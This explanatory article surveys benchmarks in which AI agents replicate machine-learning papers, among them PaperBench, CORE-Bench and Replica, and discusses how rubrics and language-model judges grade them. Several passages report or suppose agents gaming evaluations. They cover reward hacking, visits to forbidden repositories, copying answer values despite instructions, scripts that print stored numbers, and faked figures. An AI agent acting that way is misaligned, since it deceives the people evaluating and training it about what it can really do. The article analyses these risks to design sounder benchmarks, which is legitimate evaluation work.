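# Replicating machine-learning papers as a test and training ground for AI agents, graded by rubrics and language-model judges

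## What it means to have an AI agent replicate a paper

Replicating a paper means giving an AI agent a published paper and having it rebuild the experiments and reproduce the results. Machine learning suits this task because most of its experiments are computer programs and need no laboratory. Grading an attempt by hand can take an expert tens of hours, so researchers usually have a second language model grade it against a list of criteria. They use the grade to measure how much research AI can do unaided, or as a training signal. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, tests agents on 20 papers. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), from the company Inherent, introduces a collection of 310 tasks called Replica and an agent, Faraday, trained on most of them.

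### One figure in one hour

One of the Replica tasks comes from *Learning Precise Timing with LSTM Recurrent Networks*, a 2002 paper by Felix Gers, Nicol Schraudolph and Jürgen Schmidhuber. An LSTM is a neural network that takes in a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of it. The paper is about extra connections, called peepholes, that feed the memory's contents to the parts of the network that control it. Judging by the task's grading criteria, Figure 4 plots how much training a network needs before it can measure the gaps between spikes in a signal, and how that amount changes as the shortest gap grows. Inherent's software cuts this figure out of the PDF, and the agent has to reproduce it by running the experiment.

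An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It issues a command, such as one to open a file or run a script, reads the text output, and uses it to choose the next command. Here the agent starts with the cut PDF, the figure's caption and a page of instructions. Its machine has common research software, internet access and a one-seventh share of an Nvidia H200, a graphics processor (GPU) for AI work. The agent has sixty minutes. Its environment consists of the files, the processor, the clock and anything else its commands can affect. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the first command until the agent stops or the hour runs out.

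The instructions forbid the agent from downloading the original paper, borrowing existing code for it, inventing the data points, or working them out from numbers elsewhere in the text. If the full experiment will not fit into the hour, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version that does and explain what it cut, but it loses marks for shrinking an experiment that would have fitted. It must leave behind the plot, a write-up and the history of its code.

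Falck and colleagues use GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, as the judge, and give it ten minutes to examine the agent's files, a log of everything the agent did and the original figure. The judge works from a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model has written for this one figure. An agent gets full marks for implementation if it builds both the peephole network and the older design and trains them on the spike task at several gap lengths. An agent that uses the same off-the-shelf network for both and only changes a setting gets about half, although it could still draw two neat, correctly labelled curves. The judge scores implementation and four other headings between 0 and 1, and the average is the reward for the rollout. During training, an algorithm adjusts the agent's model so that behaviour with a higher reward becomes more likely.

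### Running the authors' code, completing it, or doing without it

Writers on this subject use "reproduce" and "replicate" in several different senses, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one is meant. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) defines reproduction, also called computational reproduction, as confirming a finding by running existing code, and replication as confirming it by writing new code from the paper's description.

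Getting someone else's code to run is often hard. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) looked at the 2022 edition of a challenge in which independent researchers try to reproduce machine-learning results. Of 28 papers that came with both code and data, 18 were completely reproducible, and the challengers could not fully reproduce six even after talking to the authors. The causes are mostly mundane, such as authors not recording which library versions they used, or old libraries that don't work on new hardware.

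Siegel and colleagues turned this task into a test for agents, using 90 papers from computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest of its three levels, the agent gets the paper's code and a file of instructions. It must install everything the code depends on, find the right command, run it, and answer questions about the output, such as the accuracy of a network after a given stage of training. In September 2024, the best agent completed 21% of these tasks. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Sayash Kapoor (2025), one of the test's builders, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 78% by December 2025, or 95% after the team corrected the grading by hand.

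However, "solved" applies only to papers whose code was already in good order. Siegel and colleagues took their papers from CodeOcean, a site that hosts research code in a form that others can run, and kept only those whose code finished within 45 minutes, gave stable results and ran again on the team's own machines. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) calls this a clear selection bias toward projects that were already reproducible. The team filtered this way because checking an unfiltered paper can take hours and they needed about a hundred.

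AutoExperiment, a test by Kim and colleagues, falls between running existing code and writing it from scratch. It starts from the original repositories for four machine-learning papers, with the bodies of some functions removed. The agent reads the paper, with all numerical results deleted, writes the missing functions and runs the experiment. It passes if its results come within 5% of those from the original code. The best agent passed 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two missing. Those rates come from early 2025 models and only four papers, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

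A side result from the same study has held up better. Agents with a single gap to fill did fairly well even without the paper, because the surrounding code limited what could go there. The paper's text mattered more as the number of gaps grew. Much of the specification is therefore in the remaining code, which an agent starting from the text alone doesn't have.

PaperBench and Replica both put the agent in that position. In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues bar agents from the original authors' repositories and check the agents' logs for visits to a list of forbidden sites. They also use "reproduction" in their own sense: after the agent finishes, they copy its code to a fresh machine and run it there before grading. "Clean rerun" is a less confusing name, since the code is the agent's own.

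### Why a unit test will not do

Programmers usually check code with unit tests, small programs that call one function on a known input and compare the output with a known answer. Writing such a test requires knowing the function's name, inputs and expected output in advance. AutoExperiment can use a similar automatic check because the authors' repository defines the names and commands, and their code supplies the right answers.

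An agent that starts from the text decides how to divide up the program and where to save the results. For example, one criterion in PaperBench concerns a method for forecasting which examples a model will forget. The agent's recorded scores should show that the method gets worse, on average, without one of its components, and that this holds for every model and dataset in the paper. A program could check this quickly if the scores were in a known place, but the agent may have saved them in a table, a log or a plot, under any name.

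Papers also leave out details, such as a step in preparing the data or a rule for when to stop training. Falck and colleagues describe a paper as a lossy compression of the research behind it. Often there are several defensible ways to fill a gap, and they give different numbers. To help with this, Starace and colleagues supply a sheet of clarifications from each paper's original authors. In Replica, experiments must also fit into an hour on a fraction of a GPU, so they will often miss the published values however well the agent designs them. Kim and colleagues set a 5% tolerance in advance, but with this much variation it is hard to see how any tolerance set in advance could be fair.

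Researchers disagree about whether an agent replicates a paper just by matching its results. Starace and colleagues hold that it does, by definition, and they include criteria about the code largely to give credit for partial progress. Falck and colleagues hold that an agent could copy a plot perfectly and still fail, because replication also requires a sound experiment that is faithful to the paper. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the conditions of the two tasks. PaperBench sets no limit on computing and counts only results produced by the clean rerun, so graders can tell them apart from numbers that the agent typed in. In Replica, the agent often cannot honestly reach the published numbers in the time it has, so comparing only the plots would favour a fake over a careful small experiment.

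A program can compute the reward, or a judge can award it. A program costs little to run and usually gives the same verdict on the same answer, but it accepts only the answers its writer foresaw. For CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer inside the range that those runs predicted. Where the three runs agreed exactly, the range shrank to a single value, and tiny rounding differences counted as mistakes. Other questions had more than one reasonable reading, but the program accepted only one. According to Kapoor, such flaws were much less apparent while the best agents scored around 20%, and came to light when a stronger agent began to solve tasks correctly in ways the builders had not anticipated. The team regraded eight tasks by hand and dropped a ninth, whose dataset was no longer online.

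A judge can give credit to an implementation that nobody foresaw, but its verdicts may vary between gradings of the same attempt (judge noise) or err in the same direction each time (judge bias).

Falck and colleagues suggest that using a judge may also reduce reward hacking, in which an agent learns during training to raise its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A program-checked reward has to be specified beforehand, which gives the agent a fixed target to manipulate, whereas a judge looks back over the whole rollout. They say it remains to be seen whether this advantage holds at scale. Their doubt seems justified, because a judge with a consistent blind spot is also a fixed target, and an agent may stumble on that blind spot in the thousands of rollouts of a training run.

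### Measuring agents and training them

Starace and colleagues built PaperBench to measure how well AI agents can replicate research. They think this ability needs careful study because a system that could replicate research on its own might speed up machine learning. They propose using the test with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which set out the risky capabilities each company will look for in its models and the precautions that should follow. Replicating each PaperBench paper would take a human expert at least several days, so a high score would suggest that an agent can do long stretches of technical work without supervision.

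Siegel and colleagues call the ability to reproduce existing work a necessary step towards new research, partly because researchers with a new method have to rerun older ones for comparison. If that is right, an agent that cannot replicate papers is unlikely to do much original work, but an agent that replicates them well won't necessarily be able to do original work either.

Replica is designed for training. Faraday, a model of modest size, plans the experiments and passes the programming to a much larger coding agent. Falck and colleagues argue that filling in what a paper leaves out may take the same skills as designing an original experiment, and they note that many human researchers begin their careers by replicating known results. Software can also turn published figures into tasks with little human labour, so the supply of tasks is large.

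Scientists usually replicate a study to find out whether its result holds. When replication is used to test or train an agent, the builders assume that the published result is correct. This is reasonable for the well-known papers in Replica, and Falck and colleagues say that Faraday's failures are not evidence against the original research. But a larger and less select set of papers would include some false results, and an agent that honestly reported this could lose marks for it. Falck and colleagues accept that they would then need judges able to recognise a result that does not replicate.

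Three questions remain open. Does a high rubric score mean the agent replicated the paper, or can an agent earn much of that score in other ways? How do a judge's errors affect an agent trained on its grades, given that training reinforces whatever the judge scores highly? And does practice on known results teach an agent anything about producing new ones?

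## Choosing the papers and setting the task

How useful a score is for answering these questions depends on which papers the builders choose, how much code and explanation they give the agent, how much time they allow, and which shortcuts they block.

### Papers that an agent could replicate

Starace and colleagues began with the papers selected for talks and spotlights at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to screen these papers against a list of conditions. A paper needed at least one substantial experiment that takes significant engineering to replicate, which ruled out pure theory and papers that mainly present a software library. Its experiments had to run on a single machine, without using closed models such as GPT-4 or collecting new data from people. The text also had to give enough detail to reproduce the results.

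The team wanted an original author's help with each rubric, so it dropped papers where at least 75% of the authors had affiliations that made collaboration unlikely, because of constraints on working with commercial labs or certain countries. The researchers then chose at random from the remaining papers, read each one for problems that the model had missed, and wrote to authors until 20 had agreed to take part, contacting 42 in all.

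The 20 papers cover 12 of the conference's topics, from reinforcement learning to probabilistic methods. But the filters favor well-documented work that can run on one machine and whose authors have time to help. Companies do much of the research on large language models, using many machines and closed models, and hardly any of it could pass these filters. This makes PaperBench scores less useful for the companies' safety frameworks, since the companies are probably most interested in research like their own.

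Builders also need some assurance that a replication is possible. Kim and colleagues used four papers that independent researchers had already replicated in a reproducibility challenge, and they ran the original code to confirm the published results. PaperBench relies on the original authors to check each rubric. Nobody has shown that a perfect score is achievable, though, and Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original authors' code to earn one, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

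Falck and colleagues chose their 100 papers mostly by reputation. The papers were published between 1990 and 2026 and are well known and highly cited. Choosing famous papers also made it easier for human experts to rate the agents' attempts. Some of the papers are by the Inherent researchers or people they know, but the team says it treated these like all the others.

### How much code to hand over

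Kim and colleagues controlled the difficulty of their tasks by varying how much code was missing. They picked 85 functions that hold the core logic of the experiments, on average 26 lines long, and replaced the contents of one or more of them with a line that raises an error. They used a function only if removing it broke the experiment. Removing one function at a time gives 85 tasks, removing two gives 977, and removing five gives 275,990, of which they tried a random 100. Four papers can therefore supply a very large number of tasks.

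The agent gets the exact command that runs the experiment and is limited to 50 steps, 30 minutes and $1 of model use. To fit the experiments into that time, the team shortened some of them, for example by training for fewer steps. They then graded 92 attempts with both the short and the full versions, and the grades mostly agreed (precision 0.96, recall 0.95).

Compounding would produce much of the fall in pass rates between one gap and two, which Kim and colleagues describe as a precipitous drop. The best agent fills one gap correctly 36.5% of the time, so if its successes were independent, it would fill two gaps about 13% of the time. Its actual rate is 9.6%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation predicts 12.5%, and the actual rate is 8.5%. The remaining shortfall may come from dependencies between functions, or from the larger number of checks that a task with two gaps has to pass.

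Most models passed almost nothing once there were five gaps, and each of the four repositories contains between 14 and 33 of these functions. An all-or-nothing test would therefore give a zero to nearly every agent that starts from the text, and could not distinguish a replication with one mistake from a complete failure. This is a strong practical reason to give partial credit when the agent gets no code.

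Giving the agent code makes a task cheap to run and easy to grade. *EXP-Bench* (2025) does this in 461 tasks from 51 papers. Each task comes with a research question, an outline of the method and a repository from which the builders may have removed parts. Software extracts the tasks and people check them lightly. But existing code also leaves the agent far fewer decisions to make. Kim and colleagues noticed that their agents often imitated the style of the surrounding code more than they followed the paper. To test whether an agent can design an experiment from a description, the builders have to withhold the code.

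### What to do about missing details

PaperBench gives its agents an addendum of clarifications for each paper, collected while the rubric is being written. Two research engineers draft the rubric, the paper's author corrects it, and the author's explanations go into the addendum. The addendum also lists the parts of the paper that the agent can skip. Where necessary, a second addendum, seen only by the judge, contains reference information for grading.

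Together with the filter on detail, this removes much of the guesswork, which seems right for a measurement. If an agent fails, it is probably because it could not build or run the experiment, rather than because it chose a different batch size from the authors.

Falck and colleagues don't fill the gaps in a paper's description. Their general guidance is that the agent must write the code itself where a method is the paper's main novelty, may use existing libraries for everything else, and should give more weight to the overall trend than to individual points. Beyond that, the agent has to decide what vague sentences mean, which is the skill the team wants to train. An addendum would take away this practice, and it would be hard to get an author's help with every paper for thousands of tasks.

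Leaving the gaps in makes the judge's job harder, because it has to decide whether an agent's guess was reasonable without the author's confirmation. It also adds luck, since a sensible guess may ruin the result and the score won't distinguish it from a careless one. This luck partly averages out over the thousands of rollouts in a training run, but in a test with 20 papers, a few unlucky guesses could change which agent comes first.

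### Time, hardware and cost

PaperBench's rules set no limits, but for practical reasons Starace and colleagues gave each agent 12 hours in their own experiments. Each agent also had one Nvidia A10, a GPU much less powerful than an H200, and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models in case an experiment needed them. A 12-hour run with o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024, cost about $400 on average in model use, or $8,000 for all 20 papers. In the main comparison, they ran each agent three times per paper, which would come to $24,000 for one model at that price.

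PaperBench also offers a cheaper variant in which nobody runs the agent's code and the judge grades only whether it looks right. This was expected to halve the cost of the agent's attempts. For o1, however, scores on the variant correlated only weakly with those on the full test (0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so the variant is at best a rough guide to the full score.

Hardware does not seem to have limited these agents. In the clean rerun, their finished programs took 5.5 minutes on average, against a cap of 12 hours.

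Training needs far more rollouts than testing. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday in 659 steps, each using eight rollouts on each of ten tasks, which makes about 53,000 rollouts. At $400 apiece they would have cost about $21 million. Short tasks on a slice of a GPU bring this down enormously. For the first 382 steps the agent had only 30 minutes per task, and an hour after that. Even if every rollout had used all its time, the experiments would have taken up the equivalent of one H200 for about 5,300 hours. (This leaves out the computing for the agent, its coding tool and the judge.)

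The drawback is that many of the original experiments cannot fit, so the agent has to choose what to cut. It may use a smaller model, fewer training steps or fewer repeats if this preserves the comparison in the figure. For the peephole figure, it may try fewer gap lengths, but it may not switch to an easier signal or leave out the older network. Falck and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, improve the instructions for a rival agent by studying graded rollouts. One rule it wrote was to preserve the property that the figure tests and cut breadth instead, such as the number of games or data points.

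Sometimes the property is the model's size. One of the Replica figures comes from *Toolformer*, a paper on teaching language models to use software tools. The figure is meant to show that models learn to do this well only above about a billion parameters. An agent can't reproduce that result if it shrinks the model below that size, so it has to save time some other way.

Experts may disagree about whether a smaller experiment is fair. The Inherent team asked authors from four Replica papers to comment on Faraday's version of one of their figures. Their comments included praise for a "nice and clever toy task design" and an objection that "the problem selected is probably too easy".

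Falck and colleagues defend the short tasks partly by arguing that running quick, minimal versions of an idea is a useful research skill in itself. They also tested whether an agent trained this way can handle full-size experiments, using eight new tasks that allowed up to eight hours and eight B300s, a more recent Nvidia GPU. Faraday outscored Claude Opus 4.8 on five of the eight. This is weak evidence, because each agent had only one rollout per task and nobody had compared the judge with human graders at this scale. If the two agents were equally likely to win each task, Faraday would still win five or more about a third of the time.

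### Few deep tasks or many small ones

The Replica software turns a PDF into a task in three steps. First, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can read images, finds every plot of results in the main text, along with its caption. Next, it draws a box around each plot, and a language model checks the box so that the software can correct a bad one. Finally, the software permanently deletes the boxed area from the file so that the agent cannot recover the image.

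The researchers checked every task by hand and discarded any in which part of the figure was still visible, the plot did not show results, or the caption was wrong. They missed some errors, and corrected the captions in 17% of the tasks only near the end of training, from step 636. Faraday was therefore trained on faulty captions for most of the run.

This left 310 tasks, with one to 13 from each paper and a median of two. The 242 training tasks come from machine-learning papers, and the 68 held-out tasks come from papers that apply AI to science, such as weather forecasting and materials design. Holding out a whole field is a harder test than holding out a random fifth of the tasks. It also means the main split contains no unseen machine-learning papers, so Faraday's scores on machine-learning figures there come from tasks it trained on.

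PaperBench has a fifth as many papers, and its builders spent tens of hours on the rubric and addendum for each. Starace and colleagues argue that counting papers is misleading because the rubrics contain thousands of separate criteria. This is only partly convincing because the criteria for one paper depend on each other. For example, an agent that cannot load a dataset will fail every criterion that needs it. For judging how an agent would do on a new paper, the effective sample is probably closer to 20 than to several thousand. Replica's figures from the same paper also depend on each other, though much less.

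Long tasks test whether an agent can organise days of work, decide which experiments matter most and build a codebase that supports all of them. An hour-long task on one figure tests little of this. For training, the variety and price of tasks matter more. Falck and colleagues estimate that papers from the three largest machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 tasks a year, over a hundred times as many as they have now.

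### Blocking shortcuts

Agents need the internet to download software and data, but they could also use it to find the answer. PaperBench's list of forbidden sites includes the authors' own repository and other people's replications. A check of the agents' logs flags these addresses and the surrounding lines, and a person decides whether the agent used the site. Starace and colleagues found ten such cases in 646 runs and set those scores to zero. The check would miss copies at addresses not on the list, so ten is best read as a minimum.

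The paper may also contain the answers. *ReplicationBench* (2025), a test built on astrophysics papers, normally hides the key values in the text. When the values were left visible, some agents scored 15–20% higher or more by copying them, although the instructions forbade it. Kim and colleagues delete every numerical result for the same reason.

Replica removes only the figure from the paper, so the text may still contain some of the same numbers. The agent may use these numbers to check its plot but not to draw it, and the judge checks the log and the code history for violations. According to Falck and colleagues, removing the figure makes cheating easier to spot, because an agent would have to download the original to copy it.

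PaperBench agents get the whole paper, including the results they are trying to replicate. A human researcher would also know these results, and could use them to notice mistakes. To guard against copying, the agent has to submit a script that runs all its experiments, for use in a clean rerun. When the judge grades a criterion about results, it sees the documentation, the script, its log and the files that the script created or changed, so a table that the agent typed in beforehand earns no credit. Without a script, the agent gets no credit for running experiments or matching results. The rerun does not prevent all copying, since a script can print stored numbers instead of computing them.

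### Papers the model has already seen

An agent may not need to look anything up if its model saw the paper, the code or the results during training. This problem, called contamination, has already damaged other tests. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing bugs in open-source software, because of contamination, and Anthropic screens the problems for signs that its models have memorised them.

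Code for almost all the PaperBench papers is online, so models could have seen it in training. In April 2025 Starace and colleagues thought this probably didn't affect the models of the day, because the papers were so recent, but warned that it might affect later ones. The Replica paper gives knowledge cutoffs of December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8, well over a year after the PaperBench papers came out, so recency no longer rules this out for newer models. Starace and colleagues also observed that the authors' code often covers only part of the paper and lacks the required script, so a model that remembered it would still have to write the rest.

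Replica is certain to be contaminated because its papers are famous. Falck and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that some of the papers and their figures are in the models' training data. They argue that this matters little because nobody recorded the process that led to each figure, the original researchers usually had different amounts of time and different hardware, and the judge grades the process more than the figure. They therefore remove the figure from the copy the agent reads, but do nothing about what its model may remember.

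The argument is weaker for well-known papers. Replica includes the papers that introduced dropout and Adam, two standard techniques for training neural networks. Even if nobody logged the original experiments, the web has many tutorials and reimplementations of both methods. An agent reproducing these papers' figures may be recalling a known implementation, which is much easier than building an experiment from a description. Such tasks could still teach it to plan and to scale experiments down sensibly, but its results on them probably overstate how well it would do with an unfamiliar paper.

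Every agent that Falck and colleagues tried tended to score lower on the more recent Replica training papers. They suggest this is because models have seen less about recent papers and because recent experiments need more computing, which makes them harder to shrink. The trend alone doesn't show how much each contributes. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published findings, gives better evidence because it sorts tasks by difficulty before comparing papers from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. It found no consistent advantage for the older papers, though the groups were small and the cutoff dates approximate. Replica has far too few papers from the past year for the same comparison.

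Other checks look for memorised answers. *ReplicationBench* took away the agents' ability to run code and made them guess every result, and the guesses were right less than 9% of the time. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* removed identifying details from the code and data and asked agents which paper they came from. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got the title, authors, journal and year all correct for only 11.1% of the papers. These results suggest that the agents recalled few specific findings, but neither check would detect an agent that remembered only how to do the experiment, which is more useful than remembering the results when replicating a paper from scratch.

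The problem also affects Replica's held-out tasks. They include figures from the papers on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. Faraday did not practise on these figures, but the model that Inherent started from may well have been trained on text about both papers. To test whether Faraday could go beyond replicating published results, Falck and colleagues had a language model make 20 variants from ten Replica figures, five from each split. Recall should help less with these variants, because each changes either the dataset or the claim.

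## Writing the rubric

Whoever writes a rubric decides how much credit each part of a replication earns. In PaperBench, people write a long rubric for each paper, and in Replica, a language model writes a short one for each figure.

### Splitting a paper into a tree

PaperBench's rubrics are trees. The root is one broad requirement, such as reproducing the paper's core contributions. Its children might be the separate contributions, and their children are more specific outcomes, such as fine-tuning a particular model with the settings in the paper's appendix. Starace and colleagues split each requirement so that an attempt satisfying all its children also satisfies it. A grader has to check only the leaves, which are the criteria with no children. The team kept splitting until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in less than 15 minutes.

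For example, one of the 20 papers presents a reinforcement-learning method that uses an encoder, a network that turns rewards into a compact code. One path through the paper's rubric runs from the whole paper to the methods, then to the model, its pair of networks, and the encoder. The leaf at the end requires the encoder to sort each reward into one of 32 bins by rescaling it to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. A grader can check this by finding a few lines of code.

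Each paper's rubric has between 69 and 1,963 leaves. Splitting a rubric this finely gives incomplete attempts some credit and makes each decision easier, but it also makes grading expensive. Starace and colleagues tried cutting the tree off at a certain depth and having the judge give one mark between 0 and 1 for everything below. On one attempt at one paper, cutting at depth three made grading ten times cheaper and barely changed the score. They call this result preliminary and saw other cases where the method worked badly. They expect better judges to need less detailed rubrics.

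### Three kinds of leaf and their evidence

A code-development leaf passes if the agent's source code appears to implement something correctly. An execution leaf passes if a particular computation ran during the clean rerun of the agent's script. A result-match leaf passes if the rerun's output agrees with the paper.

The rubric for the paper on forecasting which examples a model will forget has all three types of leaf. One code-development leaf requires code that generates one model's answers on a test set and marks them by exact match. One execution leaf requires that the script has evaluated a simplified forecasting method on every combination of model and dataset in one of the paper's tables and recorded the scores. The corresponding result-match leaf requires those scores to be worse on average than the full method's.

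The judge sees different files for each kind:

| Evidence | Code-development | Execution | Result-match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | Yes | Yes | No |
| The script for the clean rerun | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The log of the rerun | No | Yes | Yes |
| Files that the rerun created or changed | No | No | Yes |

A rubric needs more than code-development leaves because, as Starace and colleagues point out, nobody can fully establish that code is correct without running it. If they could, these leaves would be enough, since completely correct code will run and produce the right results. The judge does not see the log when it grades a code-development leaf, so a program that crashes halfway through can still earn credit for the parts that look right.

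The judge also grades result-match leaves without the source code. If the script calls a program that prints stored numbers, the output may not reveal this. The judge could detect it when grading the leaves about code and execution, but failing those leaves does not cancel the credit for the result. A smaller problem is that honest agents can lose credit for real results. The judge looks for results in text files likely to contain tables, so an agent that saves its results only as an image will probably get no credit unless the numbers also appear in the log.

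*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a newer test covering several scientific disciplines, has a stricter rule. Its evaluator deletes the agent's outputs, reruns the submitted package without network access, and gives credit only where the new run produces supporting evidence, such as simulator logs or numerical arrays. Code that looks right but never runs earns nothing. This makes the score easier to trust, but the score no longer distinguishes an agent that nearly succeeded from one that wrote nothing useful.

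### How the leaves add up to a score

Every requirement in a PaperBench rubric has a weight, which the rubric's writers set by hand. The weight reflects how important the requirement is compared with its siblings, the other children of the same parent. It does not necessarily reflect how hard the requirement is to meet. A leaf scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A parent with *n* children, whose scores are s₁ to sₙ and whose weights are w₁ to wₙ, scores their weighted average:

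s(parent) = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Applying the formula repeatedly, from the leaves upwards, gives a score for the root, which is the replication score.

Suppose a rubric has three branches. Data has weight 1, and the agent passes all of it. Method has weight 2 and four equally weighted leaves, of which the agent passes three, so it scores 0.75. Experiments has weight 3 and splits into execution, with weight 1, and result match, with weight 2. The agent passes half of the execution leaves and none of the result-match leaves, so Experiments scores (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 3, or one sixth. The replication score is

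(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.75 + 3 × 1/6) / 6 = (1 + 1.5 + 0.5) / 6 = 50%

The agent has earned half the credit without reproducing a single result.

The same formula gives each leaf's influence on the replication score. A requirement's normalised weight is its weight divided by the total for its group of siblings. A leaf's influence is its own normalised weight multiplied by the normalised weights of all the requirements above it, up to the root. In the example, each Method leaf has an influence of 2/6 × 1/4, or about 8 percentage points. The result-match branch as a whole has an influence of 3/6 × 2/3, or one third, so an agent that passed everything else would score 67% without matching any of the paper's results.

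These figures depend on the weights, which are a matter of judgement. Starace and colleagues accept that many other versions of their rubrics would be no less valid. If the three branches in the example had equal weights, the same attempt would score 64% instead of 50%. Scores are therefore more useful for comparing agents on the same rubric than for measuring how much of a paper an agent has replicated. Different weights could change even the comparison if one agent is better at writing code and another at getting results.

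### Why counting leaves is misleading

The largest PaperBench rubric is for a paper on physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy physical equations. It has 1,963 leaves, of which 1,815 are execution, 126 are code-development and 22 are result-match. These counts alone are not enough to conclude that results hardly matter in this rubric or that the score mostly measures whether programs ran.

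To find out how much the results matter in a real rubric, one has to multiply out the weights. Leaf counts don't show this, because a branch has the same influence however many leaves it contains. In the worked example, suppose the execution branch had 1,815 equally weighted leaves and the result-match branch had 22. Each execution leaf would be worth less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and each result-match leaf about 1.5 points, or 165 times as much.

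PaperBench has 8,316 leaves across its 20 papers, and 566 of them (7%) are result-match leaves. The physics paper supplies 24% of all leaves but determines only 5% of an agent's average score, because each paper counts equally. The share of leaves an agent passes could therefore differ greatly from its replication score.

### Criteria that depend on one another

An agent normally has to build the method and run the experiment before it can produce the right result. In PaperBench's rubrics, later siblings depend on earlier ones, but the rubrics don't specify which ones, and the scoring formula ignores the order.

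This has two effects. One early mistake can make the agent fail many later criteria, so the score may exaggerate how much of the work was wrong. An agent can also earn credit for a later step after failing the step it depends on. In the example, suppose the failed Method leaf was the component the experiments were meant to test. Experiments run without it show very little, but the agent still earns half the execution credit. If the rubric made that credit depend on the component, the score would fall from 50% to 42%.

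Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics could include a dependency graph showing which requirements depend on which others. A strict graph would make scores harder to inflate, but it would also make grading mistakes more serious, because a judge that wrongly failed one early leaf would remove the credit for everything that depended on it. Their judge receives some of the preceding criteria as background when it grades a leaf, with instructions not to grade them.

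### The cost of writing rubrics by hand

Each PaperBench rubric took tens of hours of work over several weeks, from the first reading of the paper to the author's approval. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to train others to write rubrics to their standard. These difficulties limit how far anyone can extend the test, and they would be a much bigger problem for training AI agents. Even if an expert needed only an hour for each of the 36,000 tasks that a year's conference papers might supply, the work would occupy about 20 people full time for a year.

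In early 2025, Starace and colleagues tried to save this labour by having models write the rubrics. They found that models such as o1 were excellent at explaining and summarising papers but could not write a reliable rubric from start to finish. The rubrics were also so complex that a model's version was difficult to check. The researchers thought it more promising for people and models to write rubrics together, or for models to criticise drafts.

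### Replica's five headings

Falck and colleagues leave the writing to a model, Claude Opus 4.7, and make the rubric much simpler. They wrote a short meta-prompt, a set of instructions for producing rubrics, and the model uses it to write a separate rubric for each figure. Every rubric covers five dimensions:

- how closely the new figure looks like the original;
- how well the replication supports the paper's scientific claim;
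- whether the experiment implements and tests what the paper describes;
- whether the agent made good use of its time and computing;
- whether the agent behaved with integrity, following its instructions and not cheating.

The reward is the average of the five scores, so the rubric is equivalent to a PaperBench tree with five equally weighted leaves, except that leaves can earn partial credit.

Only the first two dimensions are about the outcome. An honest agent that builds the right experiment, uses its hour well and follows the rules can score up to 60%, even if its figure neither looks like the original nor supports the claim. An agent that fakes a perfect-looking figure might score 20%, if the judge notices and gives it nothing on the other four dimensions. Ranking the honest agent higher seems right for training on such short experiments. But averaging also limits the penalty for some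 cheating, since an agent that breaks a rule and does everything else well loses at most 20 points, unless the judge also marks it down on another dimension.

Falck and colleagues hide the original figure from the model that writes the rubric, though the judge sees it later. They want the rubric to capture the paper's claim, and a model that saw the figure might focus on axis ranges, formatting and exact values. But the model then has to infer what the figure shows from the rest of the paper, so it would probably miss a faulty caption, such as those Faraday trained on for most of its run.

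They also hide the rubric from the agent so that it learns to do good replications in general, not just to satisfy the listed criteria. PaperBench hides its rubrics for a similar reason, and its agents have to work out from the paper what needs replicating. Hiding the rubric is fairly effective in a test, but in training the agent's model can learn what earns marks without reading the criteria. Faraday's training run covered each task about 27 times on average, with eight attempts each time, so the model received feedback on more than 200 attempts per task.

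### Can a model write a good rubric?

In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) evaluate model-written rubrics for paper reproduction, converting them into checklists to assess them. They describe their work as the first systematic evaluation of such rubrics. They argue that some kind of rubric is necessary because a model that compares a paper directly with a code repository is prone to hallucination, or asserting things that aren't there. They also say that the expert effort each rubric takes limits the growth of PaperBench.

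Studies of other tasks give reasons for caution. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested rubrics on JudgeBench, a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two answers. With no rubric, GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time. With a rubric that a model had written from the question alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%. When the model writing the rubric could also see sample answers, accuracy rose to 66.8%. But with a different judge, or on a larger collection of human preferences, rubrics based on sample answers did slightly worse than no rubric.

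Shen and colleagues fault rubrics that leave out important qualities, mix several into one criterion, reward the wrong thing, or repeat criteria. To fix this, a model reads eight sample answers and proposes criteria. If more than two of the answers satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers satisfy doesn't help tell them apart. One filter removes criteria that favour answers from a weak model over those from a strong one, and another removes duplicates. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20, and GPT-4o's accuracy reached 73.3%.

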